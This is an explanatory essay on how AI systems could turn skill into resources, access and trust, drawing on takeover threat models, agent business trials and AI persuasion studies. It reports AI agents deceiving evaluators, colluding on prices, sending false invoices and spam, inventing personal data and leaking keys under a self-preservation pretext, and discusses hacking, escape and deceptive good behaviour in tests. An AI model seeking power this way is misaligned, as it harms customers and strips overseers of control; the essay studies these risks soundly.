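# How AI systems turn capability into position, and position into capability

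## What are capability and position, and what does it mean to convert one into the other?

An AI system's power to affect the world depends on its capability and its position. Capability is how well the system performs tasks with given resources and access. Position is what it has at a given time: computing power, money, data, permissions, trust, and control over people or machines. A model that writes excellent code on a computer with no network connection has capability but almost no position. A mediocre model that approves payments for a bank has a good deal of position. Conversion means using capability to gain position, or position to gain capability.

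Chess keeps the two apart neatly. Take away a grandmaster's queen at the start of a game against a club player, and the chances may be about even. A spectator who looked only at the board would back the club player, and one who looked only at the ratings would back the grandmaster. With one move left to play, the board is nearly everything. Over forty moves the grandmaster finds small gains that the club player misses, wins back material and ends up with the better position. Who is ahead therefore depends on the horizon, the length of time over which one judges a player's prospects. (Chess theory has a stricter definition, the result under best play from both sides, which drops the players' strength from the question altogether.)

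The chess analogy is inexact, because an extra rook does not help a player see further ahead, whereas extra compute can do something like that for an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the past year's progress to letting models use more computing power to generate intermediate steps before they answer, with particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. The computing power a trained model uses while working on a task is called run-time compute, to distinguish it from the computing power developers use for training. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) makes a similar point about whole systems, whose capabilities increasingly come from the surrounding software and computing power as well as from the underlying models.

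Training improves the model, and the improvement stays when the machines go back to other work. Extra run-time compute improves the answers only while it lasts. It makes sense to count this gain as a temporary conversion of position into capability, because anyone who competes with the system faces the better answers. Strictly speaking, however, a model with ten times the run-time compute has gained no capability, since its skill at fixed resources is unchanged.

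### How to measure a conversion

A system turns capability into position when its work earns money or wider permissions, when it persuades someone to help it, or when it breaks into a computer. It turns position into capability when access to compute, data or tools lets it do something it could not do before. For either conversion, we need to know how fast it happens, how often it works, what resources it uses and how long the gain lasts.

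In an invented example, an AI system makes 100 bids a week for freelance programming jobs and wins five, each worth $200. Its conversion rate, which is how much position a given amount of capability yields per unit of time, or the reverse, is $1,000 a week. Its reliability, the share of attempts that succeed, is 5%. The conversion rate does not include costs, so if the compute costs $900 a week, the profit is only $100. The loss rate is the share of a position that disappears per unit of time. If 10% of the remaining clients leave each week and nobody replaces them, half will be gone in under seven weeks.

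A system can also lose capability relative to its rivals as they catch up. Reliability matters more for some conversions than for others. A system loses almost nothing if a bid fails, but a failed break-in can lead to discovery and the loss of everything the system already held.

How a system gains position also affects how long it keeps it. Granted position is access or authority that people knowingly give a system, and taken position is access or resources that it obtains without authorisation. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines an AI system in charge of an electrical grid that serves two towns. Its control of the grid is granted position, because the operators gave it that control. If a fault in its objectives leads it to favour one town, and it hacks into outside computers to calculate better ways of supplying that town, those computers are taken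 position. Control of the grid also becomes taken position if the system resists the operators' efforts to remove it, because it then keeps control without their authorisation.

People can openly withdraw what they have granted an AI system, but they have to discover a theft before they can reverse it. How hard it is to reverse varies widely. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a laboratory that notices a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut it down, while a system that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers might be very hard to eradicate.

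### Bostrom's six superpowers

The idea of the exchange goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which lists six strategically important tasks that could help an AI system take control of the world, though it does not use "capability" and "position" as a pair of terms. A system that excels sufficiently at one of these tasks has what the book calls a "cognitive superpower". It would not need all six superpowers at the outset, since it could use various subsets of them to obtain the rest. The right-hand column below sorts the six by what a system gains from each.

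| Superpower | What it is for, according to Bostrom | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising the system's own intelligence | Capability |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals, overcoming intelligent opposition | Either, by directing the other skills |
| Social manipulation | Recruiting human support, talking gatekeepers into releasing the system, swaying states and organisations | Position |
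| Hacking | Obtaining computing resources, money and infrastructure, escaping confinement | Position |
| Technology research | Creating military forces, surveillance systems and the means to colonise space | Mostly position |
| Economic productivity | Generating wealth that buys influence, services and hardware | Position |

Only intelligence amplification yields capability directly. It is also the most versatile item on the list, because a system that can improve its own intelligence could build whatever skills it lacks, including social ones. Bostrom thought a system could also gain capability by other routes. A system skilled at strategy could arrange to become the project on which human programmers concentrate their improvement work, using its skill to gain a favoured position in the laboratory that would then make it more skilled. In another of the book's scenarios, a confined system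 persuades its keepers to connect it to the internet, spreads to more hardware and becomes more intelligent as a result. The general claim is that a system above some minimum level, and without competitors, could find a way to gain any capability it lacked at the start.

The words "without competitors" are important because Bostrom reserves the term superpower for a skill that substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, so at most one agent can have any given superpower at a time. In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, K. Eric Drexler objected that this conflates two ideas. He separated "supercapabilities", which are enormous by present standards, from superpowers, which also require that nobody else has anything comparable. A system could hack far better than any human alive today and still gain little if the defenders had equally good systems.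 A conversion rate therefore always depends on both the system and its surroundings.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis went further, doubting that more intelligence would necessarily bring much more power. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, reproduces his objection. Bostrom had argued that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans spectacular power over nature. Davis replied that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. A superintelligent machine might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse, since the elephant has a much larger brain but does not rule over the mouse.

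This is a good objection to a high conversion rate, but not to conversion itself. Carlsmith similarly notes that a single human without help or education would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Much of what people can do depends on position, in the form of tools, records and institutions left by earlier generations. Raw intelligence seems to have yielded little for a very long time, and then its yield rose steeply once there was something to accumulate. We can't tell from comparing brains where on that curve an AI system would start, but it would start in a world already full of tools and records.

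### What a power-seeking system would have use for

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom's argument, notes that the superpowers parallel his "instrumental values", which are things useful for almost any further purpose. For example, intelligence amplification matches cognitive enhancement, and technology research matches technological perfection. Resources are also among the instrumental values. Both capability and position are therefore useful for almost any final aim, so even a system with a modest aim could have a reason to acquire them.

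Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them, but gave no reward for touching the objects. The hiders still learned to barricade themselves in with blocks. The seekers then learned to get in with a ramp, and the hiders learned to lock the ramp away before the seekers could reach it. The hiders had no direct use for the ramp, but they gained by denying it to the seekers. The simulated world was simple, and it is unclear how much the agents planned, but the experiment shows skill turning into control of resources without anyone rewarding that control.

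Carlsmith writes that in the real world, money, material goods, computing power, infrastructure, energy, skilled labour and social influence would serve a very wide range of objectives. A longer discussion in the same work has eleven headings: capability enhancement, secrecy, hacking, compute, financial resources, automated infrastructure, human labour, social influence, technology development, coordination, and destructive capacity.

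Bostrom's list consists of skills, while Carlsmith's consists largely of holdings, such as compute, money, infrastructure, labour and influence, which are all forms of position. Secrecy is not a new holding, but it helps a system keep the others. Capability enhancement converts position back into capability, and Carlsmith stresses how much this can require. It can take compute, data and trial and error, some of which has to wait for feedback from the physical world, and a system that took vast resources to create might take even more to improve. The other items have limits too. Chip factories cost billions of dollars, new technology needs laboratories and workers, and the value of hacking skill depends on the defences of the time. Carlsmith drew up the list partly to show that getting and keeping power is much harder than seeking it.

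### Hard cases

Imagining the model's files copied to an isolated computer settles most doubtful cases. Capability is whatever the copy can still do with a given allowance of compute, and position is whatever stays behind. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues make a similar distinction in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, a proposal from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They define a system's "absolute capabilities" as everything it could do given any hypothetical access, and its "available affordances" as the resources and opportunities for influencing the world that it actually has.

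A stolen password is position the system has taken, even if the system has memorised it and a copy of the system on an isolated computer would contain it. The password opens nothing on that computer, and the password's owner can make it useless everywhere by changing it. The skill the system used to steal the password is capability, and the system keeps that skill after the password changes.

A user's trust is position too, because it exists in the user's head and the user can withdraw it. Trust won by deceit is harder to classify. Carlsmith argues that a system with long-term objectives of its own would have an incentive to behave well in tests so that people deploy it. Those people would knowingly give it access, but they would be mistaken about what kind of system it was. This still counts as granted position because they authorised it, although, as with stolen goods, the system may lose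 it overnight if people discover the deceit.

Suppose next that a system copies itself and fine-tunes the copy, training it further for a particular job. The new skill is a capability of the copy. The original performs as before, but if the copy follows its instructions, the original has gained position, because it now controls another machine. The system itself becomes more capable only if the copy replaces the original.

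The search tool is the hardest of these cases. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a system such as GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, that cannot reliably add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web and find a calculator there. Addition is not one of its "contextual capabilities", which are what it can do right now with its current access, but it is one of its "reachable capabilities", which include what it could do after using that access to get more. Permission to browse is therefore position, and the system uses it to get the correct sum. Yet the same framework counts a retrieval database, a store of documents that a model consults while answering, as part of the system, because it changes what the system can do. The same information may therefore count as capability or position, depending on where one draws the system's boundary, so an evaluator has to fix that boundary before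 measuring anything. A sensible boundary includes the model and whatever the developer ships with it, and excludes any live connection that someone else can switch off.

### When has a system become dangerous?

Sharkey and colleagues treat absolute capabilities and affordances as independent dimensions, and hold that a system needs more auditing as either one grows. They also want an audit before anyone expands a system's affordances, since wider access can suddenly increase what an unchanged model can do. The two dimensions are independent at any given moment, as strength and position are in chess, but over time each can affect the other. A model that looks harmless because it lacks access may be able to gain it, and a system with wide access and modest skill may be able to use that access to become more skilled. A capability test and a review of permissions can therefore both give reassuring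 results on the same day and be out of date within a month.

Reachable capabilities partly cover this, but the concept doesn't account for time. Suppose two systems could each gain control of a data centre. One could do it in an afternoon, with an even chance of success, while the other would need ten years and risk discovery every year. The data centre is within reach of both, but only the fast system leaves its operators no time to respond. Assessments of a system should therefore include the rate, reliability and loss rate of conversion, as well as test scores and permissions. A system can be dangerous well before it holds a dangerous position if it could reach one faster than people could notice and take it back.

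## How much position can an AI system earn by being useful?

An AI system can earn position honestly in two ways. People may give it access and authority because it works well, or it may build up money by selling goods and services. So far the first route has yielded much more than the second. Companies have entrusted budgets, staff and a lot of programming to agents, AI systems that act on their own by running programs, sending emails or placing orders. Most agents that have tried to make a profit with real money have lost money.

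### From a trial to dependence

Delegation usually begins with a trial in which someone checks everything the system produces. As errors become rarer, checking starts to take more effort than it saves, and the person grants a standing permission, such as letting the system pay any invoice under $500 without asking. Dependence comes later, once the staff who used to do the work have left or lost the skill, because withdrawing the permission would then stop the work. The owner can still take the position back, but doing so has become disruptive, so the rate at which systems lose such positions falls.

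How soon a manager stops checking a system's work depends on what an error costs. Suppose a check costs $2 and catches every error, and an error that gets through costs $100. Checking then pays only if the system errs more than 2% of the time. If an error costs $1 million, the threshold drops to two in a million, and no short trial can show that a system meets it. After n tasks without an error, the manager can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3/n, so meeting this threshold would take about 1.5 million tasks without an error. The same model could therefore earn full authority over small invoices within a month but take years to earn any authority over a power station.

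Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI systems run businesses, put an agent called Luna in charge of Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. The arrangement is somewhere between a trial and a standing permission. According to *World's first AI store manager*, a podcast episode from September 2026, Luna had a budget of $100,000 and used it to take on a lease, negotiate with suppliers and hire staff. In August, the shop fired an employee who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reported that Luna gave repeated warnings and then recommended the dismissal, but people reviewed the decision and carried it out. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) adds that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote and needed a reminder. It seems about right to give an agent that loses track of its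 own rules wide authority over purchasing but only an advisory role in dismissals.

### How quickly do organisations delegate?

The best-known case for slow adoption comes from a 2025 essay by two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation of their joint work, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". A new capability has to pass through several stages before it changes the economy, and each stage has its own speed limit. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a follow-up essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, they mention building products, changing how organisations work and dealing with regulation. Their precedents include electrification and self-driving cars. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had reorganised production around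 them, and developers of self-driving cars could establish their safety only gradually, on real roads. The limits are tightest where mistakes do the most harm, as one would expect from the arithmetic of checking.

Adoption inside AI companies has been much faster than that. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its coding agents log 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday (Linford 2026, *OpenAI's research starts compounding on itself*). If that is accurate, agents put in about three-quarters of the combined effort, but the figure is little evidence of what they may do without approval. The limits on the speed of adoption should also be weakest at an AI company, because it builds the product itself, its staff understand the tool, and they can test most code before using it. The figure is best read as showing how fast delegation can proceed when there are almost no obstacles.

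An AI system also doesn't need to be able to do a whole job to be heavily used. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tests models on its own routine work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two leading models scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including newer ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A worker who gets a third of the job wrong is hard to leave unsupervised, but can be very useful to a colleague who checks the results. People can therefore delegate a lot of work to AI systems while giving them little authority.

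Kapoor and Narayanan also point to the labour market, citing the writer Derek Thompson. He disagrees with them about AI's risks but accepts that its effects on employment have been slow, given average GDP growth, unemployment below 5% and rising employment even in some jobs that seemed vulnerable. These figures are a poor guide to an AI system's position, because a company can give an agent access to all its files and accounts without dismissing anyone.

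Individuals can ignore most of the speed limits on delegating to AI. *An AI agent gave out confidential information to save itself* (Human Resources Director, 2026) describes how the mathematician Hannah Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis gave an agent called Cass email, social media accounts, a payment card and about two weeks to show what it could do. No committee had to approve this, because little was at stake for anyone else. "Decades" is a plausible estimate of how long AI systems will take to gain authority over hospitals or power grids, but a poor one for software companies and private users. Slow institutions also delay delegation without limiting how far it eventually goes, so the argument is weaker over longer periods.

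### Competition as a reason to let go

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions could hand most of their control to AI systems even if no system seeks it. Once AI makes better and faster decisions about investment, supply and staffing, firms that insist on close human oversight will lose business to those that don't. Firms can also copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers pay social security contributions and meet safety standards for people, but have few similar obligations for machines. And when firms and workers expect AI to take over a task, they stop investing in the human skill, which makes the takeover more likely and harder to reverse. This is the dependence described above, but it can begin before the AI system arrives.

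Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people partly because they need people's work. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of GDP. If AI replaces most workers, people lose their wages and the influence they had as customers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits also has less reason to listen to its citizens. People might still grow richer in absolute terms for a while, through shares or government payments, even as they have less say in economic decisions. In a worse scenario, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and even necessities become hard to afford.

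The resulting position could be spread thinly across many AI systems. Thousands of firms could each delegate a little more every year and together give up control without anyone deciding to. The usual way to reverse this is to withdraw an agent's permissions, but that is hard for a firm to do alone because it would be at a disadvantage to rivals that kept using their agents.

The argument depends on whether firms with less oversight do better. *Why do we need social singularity?*, a 2026 critique, finds that several such accounts assume technological progress will continue without interruption while people gradually lose power. If progress stalled at systems that still needed supervision, competition would reward the firms that supervised them well. It already does so in shopkeeping, where owners who let agents run their shops have lost money. Regulation could also keep caution from being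 a disadvantage by requiring the same oversight of every competitor. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence such rules, which is a reason to doubt that regulation will hold.

### Simulated businesses

Trade would give a system position without anyone having to delegate to it. *Vending-Bench* (2025) tested how long agents could keep running a simulated vending-machine business. The individual tasks, such as ordering stock, setting prices and paying fees, are simple, but in the original test performance often deteriorated over long runs. The paper also noted that the ability to acquire capital and manage resources has dangerous uses as well as harmless ones.

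The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, starts the agent with $500 and scores it on its bank balance after a simulated year. The agent looks for suppliers online, negotiates by email, moves goods from storage to the machine and pays $2 a day for the site. The business closes if the agent cannot pay this fee for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or switch the goods, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the ranking with an average of $15,515 over five runs, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The best score had been rising by about $822 a month, and the leading models no longer faltered later in the simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make roughly $63,000, about four times GPT-6 Astra's average.

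A competitive version of the vending simulation places several machines at the same location. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a run in which the models emailed each other under pseudonyms and began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Profit earned this way is also position, but a regulator who found a real business fixing prices could take some of the profit away.

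CEO-Bench, a harder simulation from Princeton University, gives an agent $1 million and 500 days to run a start-up. The agent has 34 tools and must infer the budgets and tastes of 26 customer groups from sales, complaints and cancellations. Most models could not hold on to the initial million, according to 金融界's *AI老板500天模拟经营* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 survived both of its runs and finished the better one with $47.1 million, at a cost of $386 in model fees. Two runs are too few to show how reliable this result is, but given the large gap between models, a little more skill seems to make a very large difference to how much a system earns once it can manage a company at all.

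### Real businesses

With real customers, the results have been much worse. In mid-2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs began Project Vend, in which a Claude model called Claudius ran a small shop in a San Francisco office for several weeks, choosing stock, setting prices and handling orders. IntuitionLabs reports that a discount scheme and other errors made the shop lose money at first. A later kiosk at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal* had two agents, one to run the shop and one as its chief executive. It started with $1,000 and, Futurism reports, went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Reporters had also talked the agent into giving away its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

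Andon Labs then put an AI agent in charge of a café in Stockholm. The agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini. It had a budget of $21,000 and gave instructions to human baristas through a messaging service. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona started competently, arranging electricity, job advertisements, supplier accounts and a permit for outdoor seating. But it also bought canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used and 3,000 rubber gloves, and on some days it failed to order bread in time. Andon Labs blamed the limited amount of text the model could keep in view, which let old orders drop out of its memory. Within a month the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, partly on setup.

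Six months later, start-up costs no longer explained the losses. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café recorded fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, the fees for running the model equalled or exceeded revenue. An AI system needs these fees paid to keep running, so a business that cannot cover them lasts only as long as someone else pays them.

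Online businesses don't pay rent for a shop, but they still have to find customers. Bottleneck Labs, which runs experiments with autonomous agents, gave GPT-5.6 Sol a working phone app, a computer and $350. *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* reports that the agent made legitimate improvements to the app but spent most of 24 hours looking for a way to reach buyers, and gained five users and no revenue. The company then gave seven models $300 each and 72 hours to make as much money as they could, and none earned anything. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes one agent that billed strangers $12,431 for work it had not done, and another that collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and sent them spam. Almost every agent put itself to sleep for most of the run. Simulations like Vending-Bench provide a steady stream of passers-by, which may be why agents look so much better in them.

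The latest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, came out on 5 December 2026. Three models each set up five businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours. All 15 businesses lost money, a total of $2,742 before the cost of running the models. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fullest account. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 per business, although it sold nothing. It turned away paying customers because it read a rule about 24-hour delivery too strictly. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales, mostly permit reports for builders and funeral programmes, but spent so much on advertising that it lost an average of $203 per business.

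Fable lost $1,013 across its five businesses, but it was closer to breaking even than that figure suggests. It took in $698, so it must have spent about $1,711. Of the people who clicked on its advertisements, 1.7% bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, with the same spending and average sale, it would have taken in about $1,640 and nearly covered its costs, excluding computing. The businesses ran for only three days, and a few more sales could have changed the ranking. Even so, an ordinary improvement in selling might be enough to turn a steady loss into a small profit.

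### Work by the project

Freelancing removes the problem of finding customers, since the client has already described and priced the job. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers completed through the website Upwork. The projects range from architecture and animation to data analysis, and the median one took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects where they decide the client would.

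The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) by 新智元, a Chinese technology publication. US export controls cut Fable's test short after 218 projects, but its rate would still have been 14.6% if it had failed all 22 remaining projects. Part of the improvement came from a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. Fable also had a larger budget, up to $150 per project against $50 for the others.

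The 240 projects were worth a little over $144,000, or about $600 each. If clients paid only for acceptable work, and the acceptable projects were of average value, Fable would earn roughly $97 per attempt. It would make a profit only if it spent well below its $150 limit. Opus 4.8 would earn about $50, the same as its limit. A freelancer with Fable's results would also get bad reviews from five out of six clients and would soon stop getting offers.

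An agent could avoid this by delivering only its good work, but it would have to know which work was good. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing human reviewers with AI ones, the AI reviewers overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold and Opus 4.8's by about two and a half times. In one case GPT-5.5 submitted a faked image of a 3D model, and a reviewer could detect the fake only by opening the model. A system that got better at judging its own work could therefore earn more even if the work did not improve.

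### Who owns what an AI system earns?

An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot own property, sign a contract or open a bank account in its own name. A person or a company has to do these things for it. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) explains that Andon Labs signed the lease for the Stockholm café before it handed the business to Mona. Bottleneck Labs supplied its agent's bank account and card. Anything these agents earned would have belonged to the companies behind them, which could have taken it away at any time. When one agent sent false invoices, Bottleneck Labs cancelled them all and disabled the email accounts.

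Everyday checks make it harder still to act without a human sponsor. Cass tried to buy 50 paperclips, failed the website's bot checks and ran up more than $100 in model fees. In Andon Labs' December trial, GPT-6.2 Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses and asked for human help 21 times. When sign-up forms required a date of birth, Fable refused to invent one. Gemini 4 Neon invented one twice and completed tasks that the other models passed to a person. Faisal calls Neon the most independent of the three, but some of that independence came from giving false information, and a provider that discovers this can close the account.

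Cryptocurrency is a partial exception, because anyone who holds the secret key to a wallet can spend what is in it. But the law still does not recognise the system as the owner, and landlords and suppliers usually want ordinary money from someone they can sue. A system that holds a key or password can also be tricked into giving it away. Fry, posing as an engineer called George, told Cass that its memory was about to vanish and that it could recover only by disclosing everything. Cass handed over its passwords and access keys, then posted them on a public website.

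Legal ownership matters less if the owner never overrules the system. A director who signs every document an agent prepares leaves the agent in control of the company, whoever is listed on the company register. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems may effectively come to own themselves. The law would still provide a way to take the assets back, but the owner would have little reason to use it while the agent was profitable.

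### Compounding and grants

Suppose a system reinvests all its profit and its money grows by a fraction g each month. After n months, its money has multiplied by (1 + g)ⁿ. Turning $1,000 into $1 million, a thousandfold increase, therefore takes ln(1,000) / ln(1 + g) months. That is about 72 months, or six years, at 10% a month and about 17 months at 50%. The table adds the rates implied by the best results in two simulations.

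| Monthly growth | Basis | Months from $1,000 to $100,000 | Months from $1,000 to $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Assumed | 48 | 72 |
| 26% | Fable 5's better run on CEO-Bench | 20 | 29 |
| 33% | GPT-6 Astra's average on Vending-Bench 2 | 16 | 24 |
| 50% | Assumed, and close to the human estimate for Vending-Bench 2 | 11 | 17 |

The growth rates in the simulations look impressive mainly because the sums are small. A vending machine has a limited number of customers, and its owner cannot double sales by doubling the stock. If GPT-6 Astra repeated its first year's profit of about $15,000 every year, it would take about 67 years to reach $1 million. To keep growing at 33% a month, it would have to open new machines or move into larger businesses, and each expansion would bring new competitors and new people to deal with. In the real trials growth was negative, and Andon Labs' 15 businesses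 lost 18% of their combined capital in just over three days.

Compounding also takes time that most agents don't have. An agent with a week to finish a task gains nothing from a business that pays off in six years, even though the money could eventually buy it more computing power. A grant has neither problem. Luna started with $100,000, which would take four years to build up from $1,000 at 10% a month. A small profitable business may therefore be more useful to a system as evidence for a sponsor than as a source of cash. Luna didn't need even that evidence, since Andon Labs gave it the money before the shop had made a sale.

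## How much position can an AI system gain by persuading people?

An AI system gains position by persuasion when someone comes to believe something and acts on it in a way that gives the system lasting access or authority. Experiments show that current models are good at changing beliefs, although more than half of the change fades within a month. They are also slightly better than human writers at raising small donations. There is much less evidence about lasting access. In the best-documented attempt, the person whose approval the system needed refused.

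An AI system can lose people at each step between persuasion and lasting access, and these losses multiply. Suppose a system asks 1,000 administrators for a login. In this hypothetical case, 300 believe the request is genuine, 60 grant it, and 30 leave the login open for more than a month. The system has convinced 30% of the administrators but gained lasting access from only 3%, and a study that measured only beliefs would report the 30%. Belief is also neither necessary nor sufficient for approval, since a tired clerk may approve a request without considering whether it is genuine, and a convinced one may lack the authority to approve it.

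### Changing what people believe

The largest experiments measure only belief. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked to a model instructed to persuade them of one side, and rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The effect is the difference between these participants' final ratings and those of a control group that had no such conversation.

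The models moved opinion by 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling them to use facts and evidence raised the effect by 27%, to 10.6 points. The best combination of model, prompt and training would move opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

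A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, a loss rate of about 60% in the first month. If the effect kept fading at that pace, half would be gone after about three weeks and nearly all after four months, but one follow-up isn't enough to tell whether the decline continues or levels off.

Model size made a fairly small difference. Ten times as much computing power in training went with a gain of only 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from a large body of text, were 3.5 points apart. Hackenburg and colleagues also had a small open model draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and used a version of GPT-4o trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to choose the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with the older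 version of GPT-4o. A system therefore does not need a huge model to argue well, though the small model had a good deal of help from the model choosing its replies.

Knowing who the listener was added less than half a point. Making many checkable claims helped more, but it reduced accuracy. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. In the most persuasive combinations, models made about 22 claims per conversation and got 30% of them wrong, or six or seven false claims in a few minutes. The false claims do not seem to be why people were persuaded, because telling a model to make things up did not increase its effect. The models faced no consequences for false claims in a survey, but a system that asks a professional for access runs a greater risk, since anyone who checks one of those 22 claims at random has a 30% chance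 of finding a false one.

Voters in real elections moved less. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments around national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. The American experiment had more than 2,000 participants. According to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025), about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later, which for these voters would be 1.3 points. It makes sense that people are harder to move on a candidate they have heard about for years than on a policy they have hardly considered.

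The newest models have also persuaded more people than videos made by professional campaigners. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people in two experiments. One issue was whether immigrants without legal status should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Conversations with the models raised the share of people in favour by 20 percentage points, and a campaign video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the models raised support by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video from an earlier experiment. These figures measure changes in the share of people in support, so they are not comparable with the shifts along a 100-point scale. Some of the models' advantage may come from having people's attention for longer, since they wrote more than 600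 words in a typical conversation, while the videos lasted a minute at most.

Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive, but their evidence is weak. Grok 4, the only model in both experiments, had an effect of 18.8 points on the immigration question in August 2025 and 12 points in November, after the design had changed. A difference of that size could easily hide progress from one generation of models to the next, or be mistaken for it. Instructing the models to use facts made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11. The researchers measured attitudes only straight after the conversation, so the experiments don't show how quickly the effects fade.

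All these participants had agreed to join a study, and most had no reason to be on their guard. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that, outside a survey, few people may want a long, fact-filled conversation about politics with a machine. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. It is unclear which way this biases the results, because knowing about the attempt might make people resist it, but they also had no reason to suspect a hidden motive. Suspicion does seem to matter. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was worse at correcting people's economic misconceptions when they thought it was politically biased.

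### Changing what people do

Stated voting intentions are closer to action than attitudes are, but they are still survey answers. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that messages from a model shifted attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points and also shifted stated support for candidates who held the matching views. It found no clear advantage for conversation over a single generic message, which conflicts with the results of much larger experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

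Donations are a better test because the giver has to give up money. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) gave Americans a 10-cent bonus and showed them six short social media posts, each asking for money for a different cancer charity. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had written half of the posts and people the other half, and participants did not know which. They could keep the bonus or divide it among the charities, and the researchers passed the donations on.

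In the first experiment, with 658 participants, AI posts received 14.2% of the bonus on average, and posts by people with academic training in behavioural science received 12.7%. In the second, with 642 participants, AI posts received 13.3% and human posts 10.5%. The human writers in the second experiment were ordinary Americans who competed for a $10 prize and sometimes wrote for people like themselves. Tailoring a post to the reader's age, sex, politics and religion increased donations in the second experiment but not in the first.

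These differences are statistically solid, but the amounts of money are tiny. In the second experiment, the AI's advantage was 0.28 cents per post, so it would take about 36,000 posts to raise an extra $100. With larger sums at stake, the gap might grow, or it might vanish because people think harder. Giving away a windfall of 10 cents is easy, and participants in the second experiment gave away 71% of it on average. The study also doesn't show whether an AI could gain lasting position this way, since each payment was made only once and went to a charity.

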